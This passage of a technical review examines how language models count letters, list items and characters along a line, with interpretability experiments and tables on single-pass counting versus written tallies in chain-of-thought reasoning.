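| Each token of the word | Copies of the letter in that token | Above 90 percent in the first layers |
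| Last token of the word | Copies in the whole word | Above 80 percent |
| Answer position | Copies in the whole word | Below 80 percent |

The drop from the first row to the second suggests that the model adds up most of the counts by the end of the word, and the drop to the third suggests that it loses some of this information before it produces the answer. The figure for single tokens may overstate the model's ability, because many tokens don't contain a given letter. Unless the tokens were balanced as the words were, a probe that always predicted zero would do fairly well.

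Activation patching revealed no heads that specialize in carrying the count to the answer position. Restoring the attention output of a single layer recovered less than 5 percent of the preference for the correct answer, and these effects were spread over many layers. Some individual heads had larger effects, but their attention followed no recognizable pattern.

Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the right count and that late components then suppress it. To measure this, they used the logit lens to track the gap

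Δ_p = P(stated answer) − P(correct answer)

through the layers, in about 100 prompts that each model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer raised the probability of the default answer by about 30 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the rise was about 7 points, and nearly all of it came from the last MLP block.

This shows that late components favor a default answer, but not that they replace a correct one. A model outputs its most probable answer, so whenever it is wrong, the gap must be positive at the output and must arise somewhere in the model. The gap would also arise if the correct answer had never been ahead and the default formed in the last layer. When the letter occurs once, the same push toward "1" makes the answer correct. The probes don't resolve this either, for the same reasons as with item counts.

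### Letter counting in recent models

By late 2025, leading models correctly answered how many r's are in "strawberry" when asked directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents evidence that companies had trained recent models on this question. If so, a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general. The paper also shows that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made mistakes in November 2025 after small changes to the question. For example, Gemini failed when the word had an extra r and a distracting parenthesis. These failures were selected, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026), which tests nine advanced models on practical tasks such as reading maps made of text, also describes letter counting as a continuing weakness.

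In September 2026, a video of ChatGPT's voice mode miscounting the e's in "seventeen" spread widely. As Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, the model spelled the word correctly but kept giving the number of e's as three instead of four. According to an OpenAI employee, voice mode was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, and not GPT-6, so the example doesn't show how well the best models of the time could count letters. There seems to be no systematic test of letter counting yet for the frontier models of late 2026.

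### Counting characters to the end of a line

Models do much better at another task that depends on characters inside tokens. Source code, emails and scanned articles often have lines of limited width, so a model predicting such text has to recognize when a line is full. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model was predicting line breaks in the right places with high probability.

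In one of their prompts, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", takes up 10 characters, including the space before it and the period after it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

During training, the model learns each token's approximate length in characters and stores it in the token's embedding. Attention heads in the first two layers use these lengths to count the characters since the last newline. The heads use the newline as a fixed reference, much as small networks use the start token.

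Each of these heads attends only to the newline for the first s tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over up to r recent tokens. Since a token has about four characters on average, the head's output stands for roughly

- 4s characters while it attends to the newline
- 4(s + r) characters once the newline is out of its range

For a head with s = 4 and r = 8, these are 16 and 48 characters. The head then raises its estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter. Different heads have different ranges, and their outputs add up to a count for the whole line. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers predict it with an R² of 0.97. The result is close to the sum of the token lengths, but the model estimates it from the number of tokens and corrects for their lengths instead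 of adding one token after another.

The model stores this count along a curve formed by the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation in these vectors. On a straight line, 150 counts would either lie too close together or need very long vectors at the high end. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighboring counts apart while the vectors stay about the same length. The count is still imprecise. A probe that picks one of the 150 values has a typical error of 5 characters.

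The model works out how much room is left by comparing the character count with the width of earlier lines, which it stores at the newlines. Certain attention heads rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes them attend strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full. A single head could fail to distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads that respond at different distances from the end. In late layers, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate most words that fit from those that don't.

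Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this count. Removing the six dimensions in one early layer harmed predictions mainly where a newline came next. Replacing the example's count of 42 with other counts, at the last two tokens in three early layers, changed whether the model started a new line. By contrast, Dai and Fan could edit item counts at the answer position with almost no effect on the answer.

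The count can also be disrupted because it depends on a reference point. In files that record changes to code, the characters "@@" can mark where to start counting. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the example without changing the line's length, some of the heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most had a moderate effect, and the few that severely disrupted the prediction were mainly marks used in code.

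### The same count in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) used open-weight models to repeat part of the study. They wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged, and fitted linear probes to predict the number of characters since the last newline.

| Model | Newlines predicted (%) | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
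|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78 | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63 | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 64 | 0.72 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36 | 0.74 | 3 |

GPT-2 models predicted only 12 to 20 percent of the newlines. The largest GPT-2 model did much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone does not produce the skill, and Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more. In most of the models they probed, the average vectors again formed a smooth curve, this time mostly in three dimensions. The count was easiest to read at layer 3 or later, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku it was clear after the first two layers.

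Sinii and Balagansky replicated the finding that models store the count, but they did not edit any vectors, so they did not test whether the models use it. A probe could also do well by tracking the number of tokens, which rises with the number of characters. A readable count is again not enough for predicting newlines, since the count is slightly easier to read in the smaller of the two Pythia models, which predicts far fewer of them.

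### Three kinds of count compared

| | Items in a list | Letters in a word | Characters along a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each step adds | 1 per matching item | The copies of the letter in each token, such as 0, 1 and 2 | The length of each token, about 4 characters on average |
| Source of the number added | The item itself, once the model has recognized it | Spelling learned in training | Token lengths learned in training and present in the embeddings |
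| Where the total is | At the items and the separators between them | Readable at the word's last token, but with no proof that the model uses it | At each token of the line, on a curve in about six dimensions |
| Precision needed | Exact | Exact | Exact only when the next word barely fits or barely doesn't |
| What breaks it | Long lists, irregular separators and, in some models, a new symbol | Repeated letters, unfamiliar tokens and a preference for a default answer | Marks that draw attention away from the newline |

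Training probably explains much of the difference between counting letters and tracking line lengths. A token has only one length, but a separate count for each of the 26 letters. Every line break in wrapped text also gives the model feedback on its estimate of the line's length, while ordinary text seldom depends on how many r's a word contains.

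## Counting by writing out a tally

In a single pass, only higher layers can use what a layer has computed. If layer 25 computes that the list so far contains seven apples, no head in layer 5 can use that result, at this position or any later one. Writing the count out removes this restriction, because the token "7" is embedded as input to the next pass, where every layer can use it.

*Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent* (2024) describes this as turning the model's internal vector into text and the text back into a vector, and illustrates it with GPT-4's written steps for counting, sorting and addition. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) writes one such step as

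h_{t+1} = f(Embed(o_t), x_{t+1})

where o_t is the token just written, x_{t+1} the next piece of input, h_{t+1} the new internal vector and f the network. A recurrent network updates its state in the same way. If the model can write as many tokens as it needs, and if each token preserves the state exactly, the number of steps has no limit.

A single token can hold very little of the model's internal state. In Qwen3-8B, choosing one of about 152,000 tokens conveys about 17 bits, while the vector used to choose it has 4,096 numbers. Seventeen bits are still plenty for a count, but the model has to write down the right quantity. *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024) gives the example of a model that writes a running sum when the task is to count how often something appears. Because the model never writes the count, the next step can't continue from it.

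The formula leaves out a second route, in which later tokens attend to the vectors stored at the written tokens. These vectors may contain more information than the text does.

### Records in a long text

Shan and colleagues gave the same passages with scattered records to twelve models, once with reasoning off and once with it on. For two of the twelve, the comparison was between separately trained versions. Accuracy was 28 to 63 percentage points higher with reasoning on, averaged over 1 to 20 records and passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

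| Model | Single-pass answer (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 35.5 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 29.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 51.8 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.8 | 98.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 4B | 28.4 | 59.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B (pair) | 50.1 | 78.1 |

Reasoning helps most with larger counts. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of single-pass answers was 100 percent for three records, 30 percent for ten and zero for twenty.

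Long passages remain difficult even with reasoning. Gemma-4-E4B always counted five records correctly in passages of 1,000 tokens, but only 43 percent of the time in passages of 20,000. When passages of 100,000 tokens contained a single record, Qwen3-32B answered correctly for 22 of 30 without reasoning and 14 of 30 with it. In 12 of its 16 failures with reasoning, it reached the limit of 4,096 output tokens, usually while repeating itself.

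### Finding the next record

To answer in a single pass, a model's attention heads at the answer position have to gather information from all the records at once, while a model that writes a tally has to use only one record at a time. Shan and colleagues measured attention at the token just before each listed item and found heads that concentrate on the next record in the passage. In one example from Qwen3-8B, about 90 percent of the attention that a single head gave to records went to the next one.

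Shan and colleagues then switched off the heads that did this most, from one step of the tally to the end of the answer. They did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the failure rate.

| | Qwen3-8B, selected heads | Qwen3-8B, random heads | Gemma-4-E4B, selected heads | Gemma-4-E4B, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next record wrong | 60 | 10 | 80 | 6.7 |
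| Final count wrong | 100 | 36.7 | 100 | 56.7 |

The next record is a better measure than the final count, because the heads stayed off while the model wrote the rest of its answer, and turning off even random heads made many final counts wrong. The test covered only ten tallies per model, but the difference for the next record is large.

Many heads in Qwen can find the next record. When Shan and colleagues switched off 64 of its 1,152 heads, Qwen still found the next record in at least nine of ten cases, and it began to fail often only when they switched off 128. In Gemma, switching off head 5 in layer 30 alone left one case in ten correct. This head attends to one record when Gemma is writing a tally, but it is also among the heads that attend broadly to all the records when Gemma answers in a single pass. So, at least in Gemma, writing a tally does not require a separate set of heads.

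### How the model keeps its place

To find the next record, the model has to track how far it has got. Numbers in the tally would make this easy, so Shan and colleagues used tallies without numbers. When the model had listed five cities, for example, they replaced the vectors at the fifth city in the tally with those from the sixth and let the model continue. The text still ended with the fifth city, but the model usually skipped the sixth and wrote the seventh.

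Moving vectors from a later item to an earlier one made the model skip ahead in 24 of 30 trials in Qwen and 21 of 30 in Gemma. When each item got its own vectors back, this happened in 0 trials in Qwen and 2 in Gemma. After a skip, the next city was also the right one in 24 of 24 cases in Qwen and 20 of 21 in Gemma, without another edit. Moving vectors from an earlier item to a later one made the model repeat a city in 29 of 30 trials in Qwen and 22 of 30 in Gemma.

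So the model tracks its position in the tally through the vectors at the latest item, but those vectors need not encode the position as a number. The vectors at the sixth item also encode the name of the sixth city, and a model could use that name to find the next record without a count. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their edit moves both kinds of information together. Taking the sixth item's vectors from a tally of different cities would separate them. If the model then continued with the seventh record of its own passage, it would have to be using the number.

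The numbers are easier to read in a tally than in the passage, but how much easier depends on which tallies are included. Shan and colleagues assigned each vector to the nearest average, as they had for the records. In Qwen, this gave the right number for 98 percent of the items in tallies, compared with 46 percent of the records. But they had selected only correct tallies with consecutive numbers, so each item's vector could simply reflect the number written in front of it. Across all tallies, the figure was 59 percent for Qwen and 72 percent for Gemma, compared with 46 and 40 percent for the records. In tallies without numbers, it was 70 percent for Qwen and 48 percent for Gemma.

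### Reading the total from the tally

Shan and colleagues also tested where the final count comes from. After the model wrote its tally, they set the vectors of either the original records or the tally to zero and asked for the total. They repeated the test with reasoning mode off, instructing the model to list the records as bullet points without numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct totals.

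| | Nothing removed | Records removed | Tally removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 97 | 97 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, reasoning | 70 | 70 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B, bullet points | 100 | 91 | 12 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, bullet points | 79 | 62 | 30 |

With reasoning on, the models no longer need the original records by the time they state the total. Many of the tallies they write contain numbers, so the model may only have to copy the last one. A tally written as bullet points has no number to copy, and removing the records then makes the count somewhat less accurate, though most of the information still comes from the written list.

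A model that writes a list without numbers still has to count the bullet points in a single pass, but a short, regular list is much easier to count than records scattered through 10,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B can count 25 identical letters in a single pass, so it should be able to count ten bullet points. The results also show that a model does not need a special reasoning mode to benefit from writing out a list. Qwen produced a complete list and the right total for 297 of 300 passages, and Gemma for 229.

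### Small networks trained with and without tallies

Shan and colleagues also tested whether tallies help in an otherwise identical design. Alongside the small transformer that states the total at once, they trained one that first lists the matching characters in order, without numbers. Both had about 12.7 million parameters and had to count how often any of three given characters occurred among 256 scrambled characters from Shakespeare.

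The network with tallies was right on 95 of 100 test inputs, and the network without them on 21. In the network with tallies, attention heads that find the next match appeared in the last layer. Each result comes from a single training run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to the small number of test inputs.

The network that wrote tallies also got feedback on every matching character during training, while the other network got feedback only on the total. The experiment therefore shows that training on tallies works better, but not how much of the benefit comes from the extra steps at test time.

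The network learned to read a total from a tally long before it could write a correct tally itself. After 400 of 10,000 training steps, when the researchers supplied a correct tally, a classifier could read the right total from the network's vectors every time. When the network had to write its own tally, only 12 percent of its totals were right.

Reading the total may have been especially easy here. The input always had the same length and each listed character added two tokens, so the total could be calculated from the answer's position alone. That could explain why the trained network still got 59 percent of totals right when Shan and colleagues set the tally's vectors to zero, which left all positions unchanged.

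### How small errors add up

A tally replaces one difficult step with many easy ones, and each of these can go wrong. If a model fails at each of N records independently with probability γ, the chance of a correct total is

(1 − γ)^N

With a miss rate of 1 percent per record, about 82 percent of totals for 20 records are right (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). With a miss rate of 5 percent, 36 percent are. Even at 1 percent, half the totals would be wrong at 69 records. A tally therefore lets a model count longer lists, but accuracy still falls as the list grows.

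Shan and colleagues fitted a version of this formula to their results, with one miss rate for each passage length and a fixed rate of other failures. For counts left out of the fit, it predicted the median accuracy across models with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. The fit is good, but they inferred the miss rates from the totals rather than observing them directly. The formula also assumes that errors never cancel, although a model that misses one record and lists another twice still gets the right total.

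The miss rate rises with passage length, but the rise is hard to extrapolate. Shan and colleagues fitted several curves to the miss rates on passages of up to 20,000 tokens, and even the best curve was off by 44 percentage points for Qwen3-32B on longer passages.

### Lists divided by bars

Repeated apples are harder to name in a tally than records about different cities, so in their 2026 study Hasani and colleagues used vertical bars to divide rows of identical words into parts. Each part had 6 to 9 items for the open-weight models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared lists with and without bars, and answers with and without written steps. On lists with bars, the written steps gave the count of each part before the total. The table shows the percentage of correct totals.

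| Model | Items | No bars, total only | No bars, written steps | Bars, total only | Bars, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–20 | 38 | 45 | 20 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11–20 | 80 | 29 | 8 | 84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24 | 26 | 11 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51–60 | 52 | 95 | 82 | 97 |
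| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20 | 60 | 79 | 91 |

Combining bars with written steps gave the best result in every row. In most models, neither helped much alone, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the clear exception, gained from either. Hasani and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 75 percent on 41 to 50 items with bars alone and 52 percent with both, so some models can combine the parts within a single pass.

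Splitting a list with bars alone often makes counting worse because the running count restarts at each bar. Using CountScope, Hasani and colleagues found that the last comma in each part reliably carries that part's count. No single item then carries the total, so a model that reads the largest running count will give the size of the largest part. On lists of 11 to 30 items, 43.6 percent of Llama's wrong answers equaled that size, as did 13 percent of Qwen's.

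When the model writes out steps, it can read one part's count at a time. As Qwen2.5-7B writes the number for a part, attention in layers 19 to 23 peaks at that part's last item and last comma. Setting the vectors of these two tokens to zero sharply lowered the probability of the right number. Hasani and colleagues also blocked attention heads one at a time and found that head 13 in layer 22 mattered most for writing the part counts, and head 1 in the same layer for the final sum. When writing the final sum, the model attends strongly to the numbers it has written and only weakly to the original items.

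Researchers tested whether the sum depends on the written steps by swapping one step between two answers. The model had written part counts of 7, 4 and 8 (sum 19) in one answer and 5, 6 and 3 (sum 14) in the other. The researchers swapped the vectors in layers 18 to 24 at the second part's number and at the colon and space before it. The totals changed to 7 + 6 + 8 = 21 and 5 + 4 + 3 = 12.

The written digits did not change in this experiment. The first answer still contained a 4 for its second part, but the model added 6. So when the vectors stored at the written number don't match the text, the sum follows the vectors. Normally the two match, because the model computes the vectors from the text.

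Hasani and colleagues' own figures suggest that this method still has an upper limit, although they argue that it removes any fixed limit as long as each part is small enough. Qwen2.5-7B got 95 percent of lists of 11 to 20 items right. These lists had about two parts, so it counted each part correctly about 97 percent of the time. At that rate, it should get about 85 percent of lists with six parts right. On lists of 41 to 50 items, which had about six parts of the same size, it got only 24 percent right, or about 79 percent per part. Each part evidently becomes harder to count when there are more parts, perhaps because the model has to find the right one among several that look alike. Most of the errors were in the part counts. The models added the counts correctly in 86 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

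### Reasoning about identical items

Dai and Fan's results seem to conflict with these gains. They measured counting capacity on plain rows of letters in 77 models, with reasoning off and on. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

The changes varied widely around the median. Half of them fell between a loss of 3 items and a gain of 7, but capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen models reached the limit of 8,192 output tokens while reasoning, so Dai and Fan retested them with four times as many. The median change then rose to one item.

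| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, larger token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 | at least 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 36 | at least 96 | 121 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 28 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 382 | 290 | – |
| Gemma-4-26b | 83 | at least 41 | at least 40 |

According to Dai and Fan, there is no typical gain because the model cannot use a note to identify its place among identical items. A model that writes "Seoul" in its tally can find that record again and continue from there, but if it writes "forty so far" about a row of a's, nothing marks the fortieth a.

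Other tasks support this. Claude Sonnet 5 has a counting capacity of 89 with reasoning on, but it followed a chain of 299 words that each pointed to the next, and kept a running total through 320 additions and subtractions. In these tasks, every line of the prompt is different or easy to find again. Reasoning also helped 12 of 13 models keep track of objects that swap places. It multiplied the number of swaps they could follow by a median of 4.6, but their counting capacity by a median of 1.07.

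Dai and Fan also classified 697 reasoning texts that ended in a wrong count or no count.

| What went wrong | Texts |
|---|---|
| The model counted its own copy or numbered list, which no longer matched the prompt | 247 |
| It kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens, or never gave its result as an answer | 195 |
| It made a slip in a real count, or used a correct formula with a number it had not measured | 151 |
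| It settled on a number before counting, or described a method without carrying it out | 104 |

The failures in the largest group are the kind their explanation predicts. The model starts a numbered list, the list stops matching the items in the prompt, and the model then stops at a round number or continues past the last item. One model counted to 1,000 and then wrote that it still had to count the actual letters. But the other groups contain almost two thirds of the failures, and many of those could happen with any kind of item.

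In 434 of the 697 texts, the stated number did not follow from the visible reasoning. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so part of the work may be hidden. Still, turning reasoning on doesn't guarantee that a model writes a usable tally. Hou and colleagues found that models counted reliably only when told to count with visible marks, whereas Dai and Fan asked only for an integer.

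### Testing the explanation

The lists with bars also contain identical items, but the bars give "part 2" a definite place in the prompt that the model can refer to. With bars, writing out the steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 91 to 100 items from 11 to 86 percent, compared with a rise from 24 to 26 percent without them. Labels should make the parts even easier to find. When Hasani and colleagues wrote "part1:" and "part2:" in front of the parts, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 31 to 40 items was 64 percent, compared with 38 percent with bars.

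This fits Dai and Fan's explanation, but bars also keep each count small, and either effect could account for the gain. Putting a single different word, such as "pear", after every ten apples could separate the two effects. A lone pear does not seem to reset the running count, so it would mark a place without making the counts smaller. If reasoning then helped much more than on a plain row, the missing reference points would be the likely cause.

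The models that improved are harder to reconcile with a strict version of the explanation, in which a model cannot tie a note to any particular letter in a row of identical ones. Reasoning took DeepSeek V3.2 from 12 to at least 80, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 20 to 60 percent on plain lists of 91 to 100 items.

Claude Sonnet 5 can copy a row of 448 identical letters exactly, so it should be able to count far beyond 89 by numbering the letters as it copies them. But the numbers might disrupt the copying, and the model may rarely write such a list. In Dai and Fan's tests with a second task, it used almost no reasoning tokens when the second task was an easy control.

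A weaker version of the explanation fits better. Reasoning gives a model another way to count, but this method has its own limit, which identical items keep low. Reasoning helps a model whose single-pass capacity is below that limit and can hurt one whose capacity is above it. Several of the DeepSeek models that improved most could count only 10 to 15 items in a single pass, while Claude Sonnet 4 could count 382 and got worse with reasoning. Some of this pattern would arise by chance, since a model with an unusually low first measurement will tend to score higher on the next one.

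Accuracy also drops abruptly at the limit. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, fell from 80 to 20 percent as the number of items rose from 98 to 107. Errors that accumulated steadily would produce a more gradual decline.

The two studies may also conflict less than they appear to, because they covered different ranges. Both tested Qwen3-8B. Reasoning raised its accuracy on scattered records from 45 to 96.5 percent, but raised its capacity for identical letters only from 25 to 28. Shan and colleagues never used more than 20 records, so both results are possible if the model can count to about 28 items of any kind with reasoning. Gemma-4-26b fits the same pattern. Reasoning raised its accuracy by 41 percentage points on up to 20 records, and its capacity for letters with reasoning was still about 40. Writing a tally gathers scattered records into a compact list, which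 a row of letters already is.

Testing Qwen3-8B on longer lists could settle the question. One prompt would contain 100 different city names in a row and another would contain 100 identical letters, both with reasoning on and the same instruction to number each item. If Dai and Fan's explanation is right, the model will count the cities correctly and fail on the letters. If it fails on both at about the same length, the lack of reference points is not the cause.
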